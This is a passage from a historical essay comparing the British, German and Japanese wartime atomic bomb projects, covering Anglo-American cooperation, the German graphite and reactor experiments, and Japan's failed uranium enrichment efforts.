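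That fall the government created the Directorate of Tube Alloys, whose name was meant to reveal nothing. Wallace Akers of Imperial Chemical Industries ran it, and Sir John Anderson, the Lord President of the Council, was the minister responsible. Francis Simon's group at Oxford worked on gaseous diffusion, Metropolitan-Vickers built prototype machines, and Imperial Chemical Industries began to design a complete plant. A group at Cambridge studied reactors that used heavy water.

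Tube Alloys was short of people from the start. Akers and his colleagues knew that Lawrence was developing electromagnetic separation at Berkeley, but they started nothing similar because Oliphant, the best man for the job, was busy with other war work until July 1943.

On 11 October 1941 Roosevelt wrote to Churchill proposing that the two countries' efforts be "coordinated or even jointly conducted". Bush and Conant had made a similar offer in August and received no reply. When Bush's representative in London raised the matter in November, Anderson and Cherwell held back, saying they were worried about American security. They did not know that a Soviet agent in London had already passed on a summary of the MAUD report.

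Churchill took two months to answer Roosevelt, and then told him only that the British were considering the matter. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, ranks this among Churchill's graver errors in dealing with the United States. The two countries exchanged information and visits but continued to run separate programs, although Churchill claimed in his statement of August 1945 that "all British and American efforts were joined" as a result of Roosevelt's letter.

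Lee's judgment seems fair, though it depends partly on hindsight. In late 1941 the British were ahead, and both scientists and politicians feared losing control of the project if they shared what they knew. The MAUD estimate probably encouraged them to wait, since Britain had less reason to give up its independence if it expected the plant to cost £5 million rather than £50 million.

### Anderson's advice of July 1942

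Akers, Peierls, Simon and the leader of the Cambridge reactor group, Hans von Halban, toured the American laboratories between February and April 1942. They found that the Americans meant to use the full resources of their universities and industry. Michael Perrin, Akers's deputy, warned that the United States would soon outstrip Britain.

Churchill discussed the bomb with Roosevelt in June and came away believing they had agreed to share everything. They put nothing in writing, which later let the American managers ignore the agreement or pretend not to know of it, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

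On 30 July Anderson told Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that the country would soon have little or nothing to bring to a merger. He also ruled out building a production plant in wartime Britain. Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Anderson could not find the steel or the skilled men even for a pilot separation plant. Hankey's committee had recommended building a pilot plant less than a year earlier.

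Churchill accepted the advice, and in August Anderson sent the Americans written proposals for a merger. By then the US Army was taking over the American project, and its leaders no longer thought they needed much from Britain, so they put off a decision.

### The Americans restrict information

In December 1942 Conant wrote to Bush to argue against continuing the full exchange. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, discusses the letter in *Conant on the role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012). Conant thought allies should share military secrets only where this would help win the war. Britain was not going to build a production plant during the war, which was why Anderson had proposed a merger. By Conant's test, it also meant that Britain had no use for information on how to build one, which gave the Americans a reason to refuse the merger.

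Secretary of War Henry Stimson also saw little reason to share, because the United States was doing "ninety percent of the work". Some officials suspected that the British wanted the information for commercial use after the war. Roosevelt agreed that month to give Britain only what it could use during the war, even if this slowed the American project. After the British learned of the new rules early in 1943, they stopped sending information and scientists in protest, and the Americans then cut off the exchange altogether.

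### The 1943 study of a British plant

British officials now worked out what it would take to go ahead without the Americans. Their estimates covered both routes to a bomb:

- A diffusion plant producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium a day would need up to £3 million for research and development and up to £50 million for construction.
- A reactor producing a kilogram of plutonium a day would cost £5 million and take up to five years. It would have to be in Canada.
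- The heavy water plants for the reactor would cost £5 million to £10 million, and uranium metal another £1.5 million.

The upper cost estimates add up to about £70 million, or $280 million. The project would also need half a million tons of steel, 500 megawatts of electricity and a workforce of 20,000, including many highly skilled people. It would require overwhelming priority over other war work, and even then it was unlikely to produce a bomb before the war in Europe ended. Everyone consulted wanted to try again for American cooperation first.

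These figures were far more realistic than those of 1941 but still too low. The American diffusion plant cost more than twice the British estimate, and the whole Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Tube Alloys was spending about £430,000 a year on research and development, while the Americans were spending £8.75 million, about twenty times as much, and had signed construction contracts worth another £100 million.

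### The Quebec Agreement

The Americans had their own reasons to resume the exchange. By March 1943 Conant had decided that James Chadwick and a few other British scientists could help enough to justify showing them weapon secrets, and the engineers designing the American diffusion plant wanted British comments.

Churchill pressed Roosevelt in May and thought he had won him over, but nothing happened. On 20 July Roosevelt sent Bush instructions to renew the full exchange. Bush was in London with Stimson and did not know this when they met Churchill, Anderson and Cherwell. Churchill said he had no interest in commercial uses of atomic energy. Cherwell explained that Britain's concern was to have nuclear weapons of its own after the war.

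Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. They promised not to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against others or tell others about it only with each other's consent. Churchill left it to the American president to decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with American, British and Canadian members, would oversee the joint work.

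According to Lee, Roosevelt renewed the exchange in return for Britain accepting an American commander for the Normandy landings. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because Roosevelt had given Bush his instructions a month before the conference.

Britain gained more political influence than its spending would suggest. Jacques Hymans points out in *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) that the consent clause was still in force in 1945, so the British government formally authorized the atomic bombings of Japan along with the United States.

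### Which reason was decisive

In his 1945 statement, Churchill said the plants were built in America because British war production was already at full capacity and German bombers and raiders could have reached a plant in Britain. Fakley emphasizes timing instead, calling it self-evident that an independent British program would have come too late to affect the war in Europe.

Bombing was a real danger, but it affected only where to put the plant, and Hankey's committee had dealt with that in 1941 by choosing Canada.

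The late date mattered more, because it ruled out taking men and steel away from the war for a weapon that would not help to win it. The date did not make a British bomb pointless, however. The MAUD Committee had argued that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no country would want to be without such a weapon, and Cherwell's remarks in July 1943 show that British leaders still thought so.

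The shortage of labor and materials was the decisive reason. It had stopped the pilot plant in 1942, well before anyone calculated the cost of a complete program, and it was a large part of why a British bomb would have come so late. Building the full-scale plant in Canada would have protected it from bombers, but the British would still have had to find skilled people and equipment.

This shortage was easier to accept because the United States was already building the plants, and Britain could hope to share in the bomb without giving up tanks or aircraft. It is impossible to know whether Churchill would have found the men and steel if the United States had stayed out, but he would have faced a much harder choice.

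### What Britain gave the joint project

When the exchange resumed, Groves gave the British his latest progress report. The estimated cost of the American project was already above $1 billion. Chadwick, now the senior British scientist in Washington, concluded that his colleagues should help the Americans and give up the idea of a wartime project in England.

By Fakley's count, the British team at Berkeley grew to about 35 people and the one at Los Alamos to 19. Others worked briefly on gaseous diffusion, but all had left it by the fall of 1944. The Cambridge reactor group had moved to Montreal early in 1943 to work with the Canadians, and the Americans joined that project in 1944. According to H.M. Treasury, these transfers ended British work on electromagnetic separation and nearly all of the country's nuclear physics research. Imperial Chemical Industries did finish its designs for a diffusion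 plant, but Britain did not test its own bomb until 1952.

The British scientists at Los Alamos were influential out of proportion to their number. Six led research groups. Frisch's group was the first to demonstrate the critical mass of uranium-235 by experiment, and James Tuck suggested the shaped charges, or explosive lenses, used for implosion. William Penney studied the effects of the blast and helped choose the targets in Japan. Britain also supplied powdered nickel for the American diffusion plant.

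Groves called the work of these scientists substantial but said that the United States could have managed without them. Lee agrees that the Americans would have built the bomb anyway, but rejects the claim in the official American history that Britain's technical and engineering contribution was "practically nil". Both judgments concern work done after 1943. Britain's most important contribution was probably the MAUD report, which reached Washington two years before most of the British scientists did.

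## Why German uranium research stayed small, 1939–1945

The German Army took charge of uranium research in September 1939, a month before the American Uranium Committee first met. Over the next five and a half years, Germany spent about 10 million marks on the work and never got a reactor to run. Historians disagree about whether its scientists tried to build a bomb but lacked the means, or never tried.

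### From two letters to an Army project

German officials first heard about the uses of fission in April 1939, through two channels. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, heard his colleague Wilhelm Hanle lecture on them and wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. Abraham Esau, who ran the physics section of the ministry's research council, called a conference in Berlin on 29 April, where the participants recommended securing all uranium in Germany and banning its export. That same week the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth told the War Office that nuclear physics could lead to very powerful explosives. Their letter reached Kurt Diebner, an Army expert on explosives and nuclear physics, according to *Piles of piles*, Reed's (2020) survey of wartime reactor experiments. Germany therefore entered the war with two rival uranium groups.

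The rivalry ended within days of the invasion of Poland, when the Army Ordnance Office ordered Esau's side to stop and took its uranium oxide. Diebner gathered leading experimental physicists in Berlin on 16 September, and the group became known as the Uranverein. One of its younger members suggested bringing in Werner Heisenberg of Leipzig, a Nobel laureate and probably the best theoretical physicist left in the country.

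Heisenberg worked out the theory of a reactor in two secret reports that winter. He concluded that natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction with heavy water or very pure carbon, and that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an explosive many times stronger than any existing one. In July 1940 his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker added that a reactor would produce a new element that could also be used as an explosive, according to *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, Walker's (2005) study of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. German scientists therefore knew of both routes to a bomb in outline by the summer of 1940.

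### Scattered institutes and 10 million marks

The Army took over the Berlin institute as a center for the project and put Diebner in charge. The institute's Dutch director, Peter Debye, left for the United States. But the research stayed scattered. Robert Döpel built experimental reactors, or piles, in Leipzig, Karl Wirtz built others in Berlin, and Heisenberg commuted between them. Harteck worked on isotope separation in Hamburg, and Walther Bothe measured the properties of materials in Heidelberg. Diebner also had a group at Gottow, an Army site near Berlin, which later competed with Heisenberg's for uranium and heavy water.

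The Berlin institute had 55 employees in March 1944. Walker prints the staff list, which includes 18 physicists, seven laboratory technicians, three cleaners and a carpenter. If the other groups were no larger, the whole project employed at most a few hundred people.

Popp and colleagues put the wartime budget for German uranium research at about 10 million marks. The V-2 rocket cost about 2 billion marks, 200 times as much, so the German state could fund an expensive and uncertain weapon. It also forced some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and others to work on the V-2, and about a third of them died.

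At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, the uranium budget was worth $4 million. The electricity bill for the electromagnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was nearly twice that.

### Two failed routes to uranium-235

Harteck and Groth began with thermal diffusion, a German invention. Klaus Clusius and Gerhard Dickel had developed a separation tube in 1938 that worked well for light elements. But uranium hexafluoride, the only practical gaseous compound of uranium, separated far less than expected, and Harteck and Groth gave up on the method in 1941 after about a year and a half of work.

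German researchers then turned to the centrifuge. They chose a design by the American physicist Jesse Beams and had the German company Anschütz build it. Shortages and air raids slowed the work. Beams studied their results after the war and judged that they had recognized the method's potential but never got past experiments. By his account, they finished the war far behind where the Americans had been at the end of 1943, when the United States stopped supporting its own centrifuge work.

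Germany had nothing comparable to the American gaseous diffusion plant, and its scientists apparently never seriously considered electromagnetic separation on an industrial scale. The Americans had the resources to pursue several methods and drop those that did poorly. Harteck's small team tried its main methods one after the other, and spent the first two years of the war on one that did not work.

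### Bothe's graphite

Without enriched uranium, a reactor needed either heavy water or graphite. Heisenberg had predicted that the carbon in graphite would absorb few neutrons, with a cross-section of 3 millibarns. Another theorist, Karl-Heinz Höcker, calculated that a chain reaction would be impossible if the cross-section exceeded 7.8 millibarns.

In January 1941 Bothe and Peter Jensen tested the purest graphite that Germany made in quantity, an electrode material from Siemens. They packed blocks of it tightly into a sphere around a neutron source and measured how far the neutrons spread before the graphite absorbed them. This diffusion length, L, came to 36 centimeters. They used it to calculate the absorption cross-section:

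σₐ = 1 ÷ (3 × N² × σₛ × L²)

Bothe and Jensen measured an absorption cross-section of 9.2 millibarns for their graphite, a measure of how readily it captured neutrons. They then burned some of the graphite, found that the impurities in its ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns, and attributed the other 7.5 to carbon itself. Even allowing for an uncertainty of about 1 millibarn either way, this figure left almost no hope of a graphite reactor, and Bothe advised against one.

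Older accounts call the German graphite measurement a mistake that kept Germany from building a working reactor. Heisenberg blamed air trapped between the graphite blocks. In 2020, Reed described the result as an experimental error that forced the Germans to rely on scarce heavy water, but in a 2026 paper, he, Popp and de Klerk call the measurement "absolutely correct" and cite *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* by Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024).

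Park and colleagues judge Bothe less harshly than older accounts do, but they still find that he used too low a value for scattering, 4 barns instead of about 4.9, which made his absorption figure for the graphite about a fifth too high. The corrected figure is 7.7 millibarns. Pure carbon absorbs only about 3.15 millibarns, which is close to Heisenberg's prediction and less than half of Bothe's figure for carbon. Boron caused most of the difference. The Siemens graphite contained about seven boron atoms per million carbon atoms, and much of this boron escaped when Bothe burned his sample. Chemists did not fully understand how it escaped until the 1950s. Trapped air cannot explain the difference, because even 1 percent of air would have raised the absorption to 17.7 millibarns.

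Bothe was wrong about carbon but right that German graphite was unsuitable. It absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the best graphite in Fermi's first reactor. Hanle reported to the Army in April 1941 that boron in the graphite might explain Bothe's result, and he confirmed this in March 1942. In a February 1942 review, the Army acknowledged the contamination but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

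One piece of evidence points the other way. In 1947 Erich Höhne, a former Siemens factory director, wrote to Heisenberg that his firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg replied that Höhne was probably right. Park and colleagues suspect that Höhne was thinking of hotter furnaces, which remove metals but leave boron. American manufacturers eliminated most of the boron by starting with an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, but Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940.

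The shortage of clean coke is a strong argument for the German choice of heavy water, but the Americans had to search for clean coke too. Fermi burned a graphite sample in the same month as Bothe and was just as puzzled by the missing boron. Szilard guessed that the boron was escaping, but a manufacturer's physicist dismissed the idea, much as Bothe had. A year later, two physicists found better coke at a small Pennsylvania factory, and the government then gave their graphite orders priority over all others. No one in the Uranverein had the authority to take over a graphite company. Heavy water was a reasonable choice for a small project, but a larger one might have looked harder for an alternative.

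### The Army withdraws

In late November 1941 Heisenberg reported that a working reactor was certainly possible and would need 5 to 10 tons each of heavy water and uranium metal. He did not mention explosives. By then the German advance had stalled outside Moscow, and on 5 December Erich Schumann, the head of Army research, told the institute directors that their work could be justified only if it was certain to have a use in the foreseeable future.

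The February 1942 review, *Energiegewinnung aus Uran* ("Energy Production from Uranium"), described both kinds of nuclear explosive and estimated that a bomb would need about 10 to 100 kilograms. But the Army concluded that neither side could win the war with nuclear weapons. It handed the project back to the civilian Reich Research Council and kept only Diebner's group at Gottow.

The scientists now had to find new patrons or risk being sent to the front. Harteck and Weizsäcker received call-up orders, but colleagues with good military connections got them reversed. At lectures for officials and industrialists that February, Heisenberg described pure uranium-235 as an explosive of "quite unimaginable" effect and said that a reactor could produce another explosive just as powerful.

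In May 1942 Heisenberg and Döpel placed uranium powder and 140 kilograms of heavy water in an aluminum sphere, with a neutron source in the middle. This pile, called L-IV, was the first German pile to multiply neutrons, releasing more than the source put in. One of Fermi's piles in Chicago, which contained about 32 tons of graphite, did the same at about the same time.

### What Heisenberg told Speer

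Heisenberg presented the result to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in Berlin in early June. The manuscript of his lecture is dated 4 June, though Reed dates the meeting to 6 June. The head of Army Ordnance and Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft production, also attended.

Heisenberg was more cautious than he had been in February. In the passages Walker quotes, he said that it did "not seem impossible" that a reactor might one day lead to explosives a million times as powerful as existing ones. He warned that the best American laboratories were working on the problem and that, if the war went on for several more years, nuclear energy could suddenly decide it. He named no date for a bomb, no cost and no quantity of material. According to Reed, he also advised that Germany could not build a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale.

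Speer approved some construction, including a bunker in Berlin for a large pile. Heisenberg had presented the work as a promising research project, and Speer funded it as research. That same month, Roosevelt approved Bush's plan, at more than $80 million, but Bush had proposed a weapon, with an estimated cost and a likely date. Popp and colleagues write that Speer started the V-2 program only after becoming convinced that an atomic bomb was futile.

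### The later piles

The experimental pile L-IV was destroyed on 23 June 1942, when hydrogen from the surrounding water exploded. Heisenberg became head of the Berlin institute that year, and Diebner moved to Gottow with a group of young physicists. The two groups then developed competing designs. Heisenberg preferred flat plates of uranium separated by layers of heavy water, which made calculations easier. Diebner spread cubes of uranium through the moderator, much as Fermi was doing in Chicago, and got better results with less material. Heisenberg continued to use plates until late 1944.

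| Pile | Date | Uranium | Moderator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-I and B-II, Berlin | 1940–41 | Up to 6,800 kg of oxide | Paraffin | No increase in neutrons |
| L-IV, Leipzig | May–June 1942 | 570–750 kg of powder | 140 kg of heavy water | First net increase |
| G-III, Gottow | Late 1943 | 560 kg in cubes | 590 kg of heavy water | Best German result so far |
| B-VII, Berlin | Late 1944 | 1,250 kg in plates | 1,500 kg of heavy water | Net increase |
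| B-VIII, Haigerloch | Early 1945 | 1,500 kg in cubes | 1,500 kg of heavy water | Not self-sustaining |

Air raids drove the Berlin group to southern Germany, where it built the B-VIII pile in a former wine cellar cut into the rock at Haigerloch. Wirtz was short of time, so he copied Diebner's cube design, hanging 664 uranium cubes on wires in a tank of heavy water. The scientists estimated that the pile would have to be 50 percent larger to sustain a chain reaction. Allied troops captured the site on 23 April 1945.

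In 2009 Italian engineers modeled B-VIII with software and found that each generation of fissions would have caused only about 85 percent as many in the next, according to Reed. The cubes were too close together. A neutron needs to travel about 11 centimeters through heavy water to slow down, and the gaps were only 5 to 8 centimeters.

The scientists may have been lucky that the pile did not work. Heisenberg believed that a reactor would settle at a stable temperature by itself, so the German piles had no control rods. At Haigerloch, the only safeguard was a block of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, to throw into the tank.

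### Whether German scientists tried to build a bomb

The American historian Mark Walker and his critics agree that the German state never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required, but they disagree about the scientists. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), Walker writes that they wanted to use fission for "powerful new energy sources and weapons". He argues that they did try to build a bomb, if "try" means working as hard as they could with the resources they had. In the book's *Introduction* (2024), he attributes the small scale of the research to the course of the war. New weapons seemed unnecessary while Germany was winning quickly, and once the war slowed down, a bomb could not have been ready in time to affect it.

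Popp and colleagues reply that the bomb program never began, so it could not have failed. Their best evidence is the Army's 1942 review. Its introduction and conclusion praise plutonium as an explosive, but the technical chapters, based on about 140 secret reports, contain no work on it or on the fast-neutron fission of uranium-235 that a bomb needs. Heisenberg had given the explosive about half a page in a 42-page report, and he described something closer to an exploding reactor. Nobody in Germany wrote anything like the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, so the authorities had no sound basis for spending large sums.

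Both sides use the Farm Hall transcripts. After the war the British held ten German scientists, including Heisenberg, Diebner, Weizsäcker and Otto Hahn, at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. The scientists did not at first believe the news of Hiroshima, and Heisenberg asked whether the report had mentioned uranium, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Walker's book.

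Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that he had always known a bomb could be made with uranium-235 and fast neutrons, which supports Walker's view that the scientists understood the principle. They had also believed they were ahead of the Americans in using fission, which suggests they had been serious about reactors. But Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, points out that the recordings show Heisenberg did not know how to calculate the critical mass in 1945, and concludes that he had not worked on bombs during the war. Walker has called Heisenberg's ignorance a temporary confusion, and thinks someone in the project must have calculated the critical mass at least once, though no one has found such a calculation.

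The transcripts are better evidence of what the scientists knew than of what they had wanted. Their surprise was hard to fake, but Weizsäcker soon began to argue that they had never really meant to build a bomb, a claim that would help them after the war.

On the physics, Popp and colleagues have the stronger case. The best evidence against them is the German Army's critical mass estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms, which includes the true figure for a bare sphere of uranium-235 and is close to the range the American National Academy gave in November 1941. By the summer of 1941, Weizsäcker had also applied for a patent that described putting enough plutonium together in a bomb for most neutrons to cause further fissions before they could escape. So the idea of a critical mass was familiar. But the Germans apparently did not go on, as the Americans did, to work out how much energy a bomb would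 release and what the plants would cost.

Walker's claim about effort is also hard to reconcile with his earlier research. In 2005 he concluded that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker had not done all they could to give the Nazis nuclear weapons and had grown more ambivalent as the war went on. Members of the Uranverein also worked on other physics, and Heisenberg published a book on cosmic rays.

That 2005 study gave some credence to the historian Rainer Karlsch's more dramatic claim that Diebner's group tested a nuclear device in the last months of the war. The device supposedly used shaped explosives to set off reactions in small amounts of enriched uranium and lithium deuteride, a fusion fuel. Walker accepted that a test took place but was not sure that it produced any nuclear reactions. Popp and colleagues dismiss such a bomb as impossible. Even by Karlsch's account, the device was nothing like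 the weapons used against Japan.

Popp and colleagues go too far when they call the missing theory the most important reason why Germany had no bomb program. A good calculation in 1940 would have reached leaders who expected to win the war soon without a new weapon. In December 1941, the Army wanted quick results, and it would have learned from the calculation that a bomb was years away and would be very expensive. Britain had the calculation and still could not spare the labor and steel. Without it, nobody in Germany had to decide whether the country could afford a bomb.

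### Whether Germany could have built one

Popp and colleagues also ask what Germany could have achieved with an early and determined start. They take costs and timings from the Manhattan Project and use the V-2 program to estimate the money and labor Germany could have found. They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach, but that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a major project by about mid-1940. They rate the chance of success as very low.

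Popp and colleagues' conclusion about uranium is sound, but the main obstacles were technical rather than financial. Germany had no enrichment method that worked, and the Americans, with far greater resources, could not start feeding gas into their diffusion plant until January 1945. A German plant of that size would also have been an easy target for bombers. Popp and colleagues say the Oak Ridge plants, at about $1.2 billion, cost three times as much as the V-2, but at their own exchange rate that is 3 billion marks, or one and a half times as much. A single diffusion plant like the American one would have cost about 1.1 billion marks, roughly half as much as the V-2. Electricity would not have ruled out enrichment either, since the American electromagnetic plant's annual use equaled about 1 percent of German production.

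The study allows four years for plutonium, from June 1940, when American physicists published evidence that uranium-238 turns into a long-lived new element, to the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944. The American reactors and chemical plants at Hanford, Washington, cost about $390 million, and the Los Alamos laboratory cost $74 million. Their combined cost was equivalent to nearly 1.2 billion marks, a little over half the cost of the V-2 and well over 100 times what Germany spent on uranium.

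Several of the assumptions are generous to Germany:

- **The starting date.** In June 1940 Seaborg's proof that plutonium would fission was still almost a year away, and it depended on samples made in a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Germany had no comparable machine in operation. Its leaders would have had to commit themselves to an explosive that no one had yet made.
- **The reactor.** The Hanford costs are for graphite reactors, but Germany would have needed heavy water. The first American heavy-water reactor was far too weak to supply a bomb, yet it used more than four times as much heavy water as B-VIII, so a German program would have had to pay for large new heavy-water plants as well.
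- **The schedule.** More than five years passed between the Frisch-Peierls memorandum and the first American test. Popp and colleagues give Germany four and assume no major delays, even though it would probably have had to build its reactors and chemical plants underground.
- **The workforce.** Forced laborers could dig tunnels and assemble rockets, but they could not replace the chemists and engineers who worked out how to handle plutonium.

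Even "barely possible" is probably too optimistic for a German plutonium bomb. The deadline may be too strict, since Popp and colleagues also mention the end of 1944 as a possible limit, and a bomb finished then might still have affected the war. German experts on shaped charges could also have helped with implosion. But six more months would hardly have made up for the missing cyclotron, heavy water and plutonium chemistry.

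## Japan's Army and Navy projects, 1940–1945

The Japanese Army commissioned research on an atomic bomb in April 1941, and the Navy began funding a second project in 1942. Neither project enriched any uranium. Japan had capable nuclear physicists, but they had very little uranium, and most doubted that any country could build a bomb before the war ended.

### The Army's commission

Yoshio Nishina ran a leading nuclear physics laboratory at Riken, a research institute in Tokyo. In the second half of 1940 he met Lieutenant General Takeo Yasuda, head of the Army's aviation research institute, on a commuter train and told him he was ready to start experiments toward an atomic bomb. In *Japan's Wartime Nuclear Development and the Shock of the Atomic Bombings*, the historian Masakatsu Yamazaki takes this from Yasuda's postwar account. *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016), by the National Museum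 of Nuclear Science & History, instead states that Yasuda contacted Nishina.

Yasuda asked Tatsusaburo Suzuki, an officer who had studied physics, to look into the possibility of an atomic bomb. Suzuki reported in October 1940 that a bomb was possible and that Japan might have uranium of its own. In April 1941 Yasuda commissioned Riken to study how to make one.

The laboratory did little about it for nearly two years. Nakane (2024), who joined the project as a new graduate, explains that the physicists did not expect to finish a bomb during the war, and that Japan's early victories gave the Army little reason to press them. Nishina's enthusiasm had also cooled. At first he seems to have thought that enough natural uranium would sustain a chain reaction by itself. His group then realized that if they used ordinary water as the moderator, they would have to enrich the uranium, which looked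 extremely difficult.

Nishina's priorities changed as the war turned against Japan. On 8 December 1942, a year after Pearl Harbor, he read the Emperor's war rescript to his staff and told them they now had to do work useful to the country.

### The Navy committee's forecast

In June 1942 the Navy lost four aircraft carriers at Midway, and the commander of the fleet asked his technical officers for a revolutionary weapon. One of them, the radar specialist Yoji Ito, asked Nishina to chair a committee on the uses of nuclear physics. Nishina insisted that the committee cover physics in general.

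The committee first met on 8 July and then about once a month. At the second meeting, Nishina said that a reactor would need enriched uranium and could produce steam to drive an engine. The members did not discuss uranium again until their last meeting, on 6 March 1943, when Seishi Kikuchi of Osaka presented a research plan.

The physicist Hiroshi Ezawa quotes their conclusion in the Nishina Memorial Foundation's *Atomic Energy and Dr. Nishina* (2019). They thought even the United States would probably find it hard to use atomic energy during the war, and advised the Navy to concentrate on radio-wave weapons. According to the museum, they estimated that Japan would need ten years to build a bomb.

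Roosevelt had approved the full-scale American plants ten weeks before that last meeting. The committee had spent so little time on uranium that it could hardly have worked out what a plant would cost or how quickly a richer country might build one. Personal authority may have mattered more than such estimates. Yamazaki, Kaji and Ichikawa report in *Comparative History of Early Nuclear Projects in Japan, Germany, and Russia* that they found Navy minutes suggesting that a strong objection from Hantaro Nagaoka, the elder statesman of Japanese physics, influenced the result. The committee was right to be pessimistic about Japan, although its forecast for the United States was wrong.

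### A bomb with water in it

By early 1943 Nishina had assigned Masa Takeuchi to enrich uranium, Kunihiko Kigoshi to make the uranium hexafluoride, and Hidehiko Tamaki to work out the theory. Tamaki calculated that a chain reaction needed about 10 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 10 percent and mixed with water. That spring Nishina told the Army that this amount could release as much energy as 18,000 tons of conventional explosive.

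Ten kilograms at 10 percent contain one kilogram of uranium-235. If every nucleus in it splits and releases 200 million electronvolts, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, the total is:

(1,000 ÷ 235) × 6.0 × 10²³ × 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 8 × 10¹³ joules ≈ 20,000 tons of TNT

Nishina's figure therefore assumed that almost all the uranium-235 would split before the bomb flew apart. Frisch and Peierls had ruled out slow-neutron bombs because they would fly apart too soon, but Nishina's group proposed to hold the mixture together in a massive iron container while the reaction ran for about a hundredth of a second. Yamazaki points out that no container could withstand such an explosion. Tamaki's notes, which came to light after he died in 2013, confirm that the design was in effect a runaway reactor.

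Nishina recognized part of the problem in July 1943, when he told the Army that the container would make the bomb far too heavy. He thought uranium would be more useful in an engine, but the Army was more interested in the bomb's estimated yield of 18,000 tons of TNT. Yasuda, by then head of Army aviation, won the support of Prime Minister Hideki Tojo and took direct control of the research in September. The project was named Ni-Go, after the first syllable of Nishina's name.

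When Nishina read in August 1945 that the Hiroshima bomb was equal to more than 20,000 tons of TNT, the similarity to Tamaki's number made him think the American announcement might be true. The match was a coincidence, since the two bombs worked quite differently.

### Kigoshi's sugar and Takeuchi's column

Kigoshi had just finished a chemistry degree when Nishina recruited him in August 1942. His first attempts to make fluorine failed until a chemist at Tohoku University told him to leave the electric current running for a long time. He got his uranium from a compound used in pottery glazes. When he passed fluorine over the uranium metal, it exploded and nearly blinded him. Tohoku chemists then showed him a safer method: making uranium carbide first and treating that with fluorine. The carbide needed pure carbon, which he made by burning sugar from home. In January 1944 he had a crystal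 of uranium hexafluoride the size of a grain of rice. Production began in March, after the Army sent officers to help.

Takeuchi had been measuring cosmic rays and wrote in his diary that Nishina had "ordered" him to take on enrichment. In March 1943 the group chose thermal diffusion. How well this method works depends on the forces between the gas molecules. Nobody had measured these forces for uranium hexafluoride, so Takeuchi could not predict whether his column would separate the isotopes, or by how much. Harteck had abandoned the same method with the same gas in Germany in 1941.

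The column stood about five meters high. An electric heater kept the inner copper pipe at up to 400 °C, and water cooled the outer copper pipe to about 60 °C. The gas filled the two-millimeter gap between the pipes. Takeuchi finished the column in November 1943, found that it heated unevenly, and spent until March 1944 correcting the problem. He put in the first uranium hexafluoride on 20 July 1944. By early 1945 the group had made six runs, each with 450 grams.

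Takeuchi used copper because he could not get nickel, though he knew that uranium hexafluoride attacks copper. In November 1944 Nishina told the Army that the gas had reacted with the walls and disappeared into them. The group also could not get the materials for a mass spectrometer, so they tested for enrichment by bombarding samples with neutrons from the small cyclotron and comparing their radioactivity. A sample with more uranium-235 would undergo more fissions. In March 1945 they found no enrichment.

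The experiment had already failed when an air raid burned down the building and the column in the early hours of 14 April. According to Ezawa, the staff put out the fire, but it flared up again in the morning and they had no strength left to fight it. They tested their remaining samples on 10 May and again found no difference. Nishina ended the project five days later. The Army accepted this, reasoning in its report that the enemy would not be able to use uranium for the time being either.

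New evidence supports the negative result. Yamagata University (2026) found an old bottle in its stores labeled "separation tube wall" and dated 11 May 1945. Kigoshi had moved to Yamagata that year, so the sample probably came from his work. *Scientific Analysis of the RIU2 Sample* (Tokanai, Ishizaki, Inui and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.72 percent uranium-235, the natural share. The material was mostly uranium tetrafluoride with some copper, the residue that hexafluoride would leave after corroding a copper pipe. The measurement agrees with the cyclotron tests, though a deposit from the wall cannot rule out slight enrichment elsewhere in the column.

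Even if Nishina's thermal diffusion column had worked, it would have fallen far short of his goal of 10 percent uranium-235, since the American thermal diffusion plant did not reach 1 percent.

### F-Go at Kyoto

The Navy became interested in a uranium explosive partly because of a November 1940 article in a German explosives journal about uranium-235 as an American "super-explosive". In May 1942 the Navy invited Tokutaro Hagiwara of Kyoto Imperial University to lecture on the subject. It then gave a research contract to his professor, Bunsaku Arakatsu. Arakatsu's colleague Kiichi Kimura warned that a bomb would come too late for the war, but a naval official reportedly answered that it would be fine to have it ready for the next one.

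Arakatsu's group mostly did basic research. The Navy increased the group's funding around October 1944 and held the first meeting of F-Go (F for fission) on 4 October. Hideki Yukawa, who later won a Nobel Prize, took part.

Minoru Kobayashi, a physicist in the Kyoto group, calculated the critical mass of highly pure uranium-235 for fission by fast neutrons, the reaction used in the Hiroshima bomb. The Riken physicists had missed this possibility. Yamazaki nevertheless concludes that Kyoto's F-Go project rested on basically the same mistaken idea of a bomb as Riken's Ni-Go. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Kobayashi's calculation, unless the Kyoto group worked out the fast reaction without realizing that a weapon had to use it.

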